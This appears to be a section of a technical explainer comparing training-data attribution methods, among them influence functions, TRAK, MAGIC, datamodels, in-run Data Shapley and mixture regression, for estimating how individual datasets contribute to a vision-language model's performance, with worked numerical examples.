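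Each example in A has a gradient of 5 − 7 = −2, for a total of −10, and the ten examples have a total curvature of 10. The formula predicts that removing A changes θ by −10/10 = −1, to 4. The true value is 3, the average of the remaining examples. The estimated change is half the real change because the formula divides by the curvature of all ten examples when only five are left. In this model, the estimated change always equals the real change multiplied by the fraction of data that remains, so it would be 90% of the real change after removing a tenth of the data but only 30% after removing 70%.

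Koh and colleagues found the same tendency in real data. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including spam emails and handwritten digits, and built 1,700 groups of examples from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data. Some groups contained examples with similar features, and others contained the examples with the largest influence on one test case. They then compared each group's summed influence with the result of retraining without that group. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, but the estimates were usually too small, sometimes by a lot.

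Koh and colleagues proved this pattern only for special cases, such as removing several copies of the same example, and constructed counterexamples. Summed influence can be misleading for a cluster of similar examples. Removing any one barely changes the model because the others remain, so their summed influence is small, but removing the whole cluster could change the model greatly.

Shapley values add up to the total gain from training, whereas the summed influences of all the datasets add up to zero at a true minimum of the training loss, because the gradients of all the examples cancel there. In the one-parameter model, removing A has a predicted effect of −1 and removing B has one of +1. A negative influence therefore means that a dataset pulls the output in the opposite direction from the rest of the data, and the model might still be much worse without any of that dataset.

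### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) instead trained a huge number of models in *Datamodels*. For one test image, a datamodel is a linear formula with a variable for each training example, equal to 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. The team trained models on random subsets of the training data, recorded how confidently each classified the test image, and fitted the coefficients by regression. A penalty on large coefficients set most of them to zero, since a prediction usually depends on few training examples. They used the same trained models for every test image.

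In one study, researchers trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train, for a total of about 1,400 GPU-hours. At the 80 GPU-hours estimated earlier for the smallest DataComp-VLM run, training 300,000 models would take 24 million GPU-hours.

The formulas predicted the results of training on new random halves of the data with a correlation above 0.99. That figure pools all the test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others. A harder test removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training images chosen for their apparent importance to one prediction. The rank correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.98, but the largest group was only 2.6% of the training set.

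A switch in this method can also stand for a whole dataset instead of a single example. With one switch for each of 160 datasets, a developer could train 400 models on random halves of the list, which would take 32,000 GPU-hours. If runs vary by 0.5 points and the datasets' effects add up, each coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.07 points. Removing the datasets one at a time would take 12,880 GPU-hours, but each measured difference would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The random design is more precise because every run provides information about all 160 datasets.

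The coefficients would measure something different from leave-one-out. In the earlier example, A and B are nearly identical caption collections and C is a collection of interleaved documents. If each dataset were included with probability 1/2, A's coefficient would be (40 + 2 + 30 + 1)/4 = 18.25. That is close to its Shapley value of 19 and far from its leave-one-out value of 1, because B would be missing from half the mixtures. The formula also has no terms for pairs of datasets, and adding one for every pair would take 12,720 more coefficients.

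### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to match datamodels with far fewer trained models. TRAK replaces the neural network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, which turns the problem into logistic regression, where influence formulas work well. It then uses random projection to shrink each example's gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. To score a training example, TRAK multiplies the test example's shrunken gradient by an inverse curvature matrix and by the training example's shrunken gradient, giving more weight to training examples that the model still gets wrong. It averages the scores over several models trained on random subsets and sets small scores to zero.

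In image classification and a language task, TRAK reached a similar LDS to datamodels with about a hundredth of the compute or less. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.355 with 100 separately trained models, and using 100 checkpoints from five training runs instead lowered the score only to 0.329. TRAK still needs a gradient for every training example from every model or checkpoint, and an LDS near 0.35 is far below the maximum of 1.

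Park and colleagues also applied TRAK to CLIP, a contrastive image-text model. They trained it on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and used TRAK to find the training pairs that most helped it match a particular image with its caption. Retraining without the 400 pairs TRAK ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity between the image and its caption by 0.36. Removing the 400 pairs most similar to the target lowered it by only 0.11. Resemblance to a test example is therefore a poor guide to which data the model learned from.

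### MAGIC

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate each training example's influence exactly. They fix the random seed and the order of the data, so the final model depends only on how much weight each example gets. They then differentiate through the whole training run, starting with the gradient of the output with respect to the final parameters and working backwards. At each step, they calculate how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the output, then how the output depended on the parameters before that step.

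MAGIC avoids the noise from random seeds by predicting how one specific model would have turned out with different data. Other methods predict how a new model would behave on average, so differences between seeds limit their accuracy. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped a random 1% of the training examples on CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's LDS fell as they dropped more data, up to 20%, because the method extrapolates linearly from the full dataset.

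MAGIC takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each test example needs its own calculation. But to evaluate a mixture, the test examples could be combined into a single number, such as the average validation loss. One calculation would then score every training example, and adding up those scores would give a score for each dataset. This would take 240 to 400 GPU-hours for the smallest DataComp-VLM model, however many datasets the pool contained, and 60,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens.

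The target would have to be a loss, because a benchmark score that counts right answers has no useful gradient. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights. Where it doesn't, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training the model for a few hundred steps before measuring contributions, but this leaves the earliest data without a score. Their largest experiment was a fine-tuning run, so nobody knows yet whether the method works for pretraining.

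### Shapley values from one run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) computes a version of the Shapley value while the model trains. It treats each training step as a game whose players are the examples in the batch. The payoff for any subset of examples is the change in validation loss when only that subset contributes to the update. An example's total value is the sum of its values from every step, and the totals for all examples add up to the reduction in validation loss over the run.

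The simplest version assumes that the validation loss is a straight line over one small step. An example's value in that step is then

−η ∇ℓ(validation) · ∇ℓ(example),

where η is the learning rate. The value is negative, meaning that the loss falls, if the training example and the validation data pull the parameters the same way. A more accurate version adds half of η² multiplied by the example's gradient, the Hessian of the validation loss and the sum of the batch's gradients. This term captures overlap between examples.

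Suppose the validation loss is ½θ², the parameter θ is 1, and η is 0.1. Two identical training examples each have a gradient of 2. The simple version gives each a value of −0.1 × 1 × 2 = −0.20. The extra term is ½ × 0.01 × 2 × 1 × 4 = 0.04, so the corrected value is −0.16 each. Together the examples move θ from 1 to 0.6, which lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.18. This change of −0.32 is exactly the sum of the two corrected values. Either example alone would lower the loss by 0.18, so each gets slightly less credit, 0.16, because of its copy.

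Training programs normally compute only the sum of a batch's gradients, but Wang and colleagues get the products they need from numbers the program already calculates. The simple version takes about as long as ordinary training, and the more accurate one takes about twice as long.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small, a language model, on text from 16 sources. When the validation data was mathematical text, scientific papers from ArXiv made up a far larger share of the total value than of the tokens. The value of general web pages was positive during the first steps, then negative, then close to zero. In another run, on 10 billion tokens, about 16% of the training texts had negative values. A model trained without them reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

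That result makes the method useful for filtering, but the values can mislead a developer who wants to remove a whole dataset. At each step, the calculation takes the current parameters as given, although they reflect what the model learned earlier. For example, captions might teach a model to connect words to images early in training, which lets it learn from chart questions later. The calculation would credit the later improvement to the chart questions, although the model could not have made it without the captions.

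Developers also have to choose the validation data before training. The fast calculation works for plain gradient descent, but large models usually train with the Adam optimiser. Wang and colleagues used the calculation for plain gradient descent as an approximation.

### Using a smaller model for the estimate

A developer can save compute by running any of these methods on a small model, if data affects small and large models in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization* with language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained each size on ten training sets and compared the losses on six test sets. The 57-million-parameter models used 175 times less compute than the largest ones, but their losses closely tracked those of the largest models across training sets, even on tests where the small models' answers were no better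 than guesses. The 40-million-parameter models, which used 370 times less compute, were less reliable on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

They also ran TRAK on small image classifiers and used the scores to predict how the largest classifier would respond to changes in its training data. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with models 1,000 times smaller. Both LDS values are low, which partly explains why the drop was so small.

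These results seem to conflict with DataComp-VLM, where the ranking of mixtures reversed between small and larger models. The training sets that Khaddaj and colleagues compared were very different, since some came from a single source such as Wikipedia. A small model can reproduce large differences between datasets more easily than small differences between mixtures. The DataComp-VLM reversal also likely happened because the models had to learn to connect words to images, which Khaddaj and colleagues' language models didn't have to do.

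### Attribution for vision-language models

Little work of this kind exists for multimodal models, and apparently none at the scale of pretraining. Yao and colleagues used influence functions to trace the answers of fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma vision-language models back to individual training examples, then to the phrases and image regions in those examples. The tasks were captioning, reading chest X-rays and answering questions about pictures. When they removed the image from the input, the ranking of the most influential examples sometimes changed completely, with a rank correlation as low as −0.80. Estimates made without the images could therefore identify the wrong data as influential.

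The closest work on pretraining covers only text. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates influence from checkpoints saved during an existing run, without retraining. It doesn't tie the estimate to a particular test, on the grounds that any single test shows only part of the data's effect.

Qi, He and colleagues (2026), in *DataProphet*, score whole datasets without training anything. They started from the comparison of 14 vision-language datasets mentioned earlier, in which they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on 20,000 examples from each dataset and tested it on all 14. Their formula for how much source dataset s helps target t is

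(question similarity × answer similarity × image similarity) × difficulty(s) × diversity(s) / difficulty(t).

Difficulty is the model's perplexity on the correct answers, and diversity measures how varied and balanced the questions are. The formula's rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.86 with the real rankings. Kendall correlation is based on how many pairs of datasets are in the right order. Ranking by difficulty alone gave a correlation of 0.27, and ranking by difficulty and similarity gave 0.66.

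The correlation may be overstated, because Qi and colleagues seem to have refined the formula on the same 14 datasets they used to test it. The formula also predicts the gain from using each dataset alone, after pretraining, and not what the dataset adds to a mixture. Choosing data in proportion to the measured gains worked no better than following the formula, which suggests that even perfect predictions of single-dataset gains would be of limited use in choosing a mixture.

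For text pretraining, Chen and colleagues' survey describes MEDU, a method that uses an existing language model to estimate how useful each dataset is likely to be. These estimates replace compute-intensive ablations in UtiliMax, which chooses a mixture by balancing expected benefit against risk, as an investor does with a portfolio.

### Contributions from a fitted mixture model

A team that has already searched for a mixture has many scored runs and can estimate contributions from them at no extra cost. Wen and colleagues describe a regression for the proxy runs of MixAtlas:

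score = β₀ + (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ) + (a term βᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ for every pair of datasets).

Each βᵢ is supposed to show what one kind of data contributes, and each βᵢⱼ whether two kinds help or hinder each other. For example, βᵢⱼ = 20 adds 5 points to a mixture split evenly between the two.

The single coefficients have no meaning by themselves. Because the weights sum to 1, adding a constant c to every βᵢ adds exactly c to the score, and subtracting c from β₀ cancels it. These three formulas, for a model with no pair terms, make identical predictions for every mixture:

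| | β₀ | Captions | Interleaved documents | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 | 40 | +10 | +5 | −5 |
| Formula 2 | 30 | +20 | +15 | +5 |
| Formula 3 | 50 | 0 | −5 | −15 |

For a mixture of 50% captions, 30% interleaved documents and 20% text, all three formulas give 45.5. Text looks harmful in two of them and helpful in the third, but moving one percentage point from text to captions adds 0.15 points under every formula, so only the differences between datasets are informative.

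Even in Formula 1, where interleaved documents have a coefficient of +5, removing them raises the predicted score. If captions and text fill the gap in proportion to their existing shares, the mixture becomes 71% captions and 29% text, and the prediction rises from 45.5 to 45.7. The three versions of the formula always predict the same score for a given mixture, so a developer can avoid the problem by predicting the score of a specific alternative mixture instead of interpreting the coefficients.

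The "contribution scores" that Wen and colleagues report are rank correlations between a dataset's weight and a benchmark score, not these coefficients. Charts and other informational graphics had scores of 0.95 for ChartQA and 0.86 for DocVQA, but only 0.01 for MM-Vet, a test that combines several skills. Data for reading text had a score of 0.86 for the maths test MathVista and negative scores for most other benchmarks. Object detection data had negative scores for every benchmark, down to −0.76 for MM-Vet, and they call it "consistently harmful".

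A negative correlation doesn't show that a dataset does harm. Suppose five kinds of data have randomly chosen weights that sum to one, and only the first affects the score. When its weight is high, the other four weights tend to be low, so each of those four has a correlation of about −0.25 with the score despite having no effect on it. If the effects add up and the weights vary equally, a dataset's correlation is negative whenever it helps less than the average of the others. Detection's correlation of −0.76 is too strong to come from this alone, so a lower detection weight probably did help. The scores don't show whether a model with a little detection data would beat one with none.

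A correlation also shows how consistently a score rises with a weight and leaves out how much it rises. Consider two benchmarks measured at four weights of the same dataset:

| Weight | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 1.0 |
| Benchmark 2 | 40 | 55 | 52 | 70 | 0.8 |

The dataset has a hundred times more effect on benchmark 2, but benchmark 1 has the higher correlation. The 0.95 correlation for ChartQA therefore doesn't measure how much adding chart data would improve the score. The search also affects the correlations, since MixAtlas chose many of its test mixtures because they looked promising.

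### How the estimators compare

| Method | Gives a score to | Change it describes | Interactions between datasets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Each example | Small change around the trained model | None | A gradient for every example |
| TRAK | Each example | Small change, averaged over several models | None | 5 to 100 models, plus gradients |
| MAGIC | Each example | Small change to one specific run | None | 3 to 5 training runs per output |
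| Datamodels | Each example, or each dataset | Presence or absence in a random subset | None in the linear form | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of runs |
| In-run Data Shapley | Each example | Presence or absence at each training step | Only between examples in the same batch | 1 to 2 times ordinary training |
| DataProphet | Each dataset | Fine-tuning on that dataset alone | None | No training |
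| Mixture regression | Each dataset | Any change within the range of tested mixtures | Pairs | 50 to 200 proxy runs for MixAtlas |
| Rank correlation | Each dataset | Direction only | None | The same proxy runs |

Methods that add up example scores are best suited to small adjustments, such as moving a few percentage points between datasets. A developer divides each dataset's total by its weight before comparing them, because a large dataset can have a large total just by having more examples. Tests on random halves of the data leave each dataset's share almost unchanged, and the tests that removed selected groups used logistic regression models and took out at most 25% of the data. These tests don't show that the methods can estimate the effect of dropping the instruction data, which makes up 70% of DCVLM-Baseline.

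In a pool of 160 datasets, low-compute estimates could narrow the list to the ten that look most worth removing. Retraining with one of those ten left out at a time, using three seeds for each, plus three runs on the full pool for comparison, would take 33 runs, or about 2,640 GPU-hours at the smallest scale.
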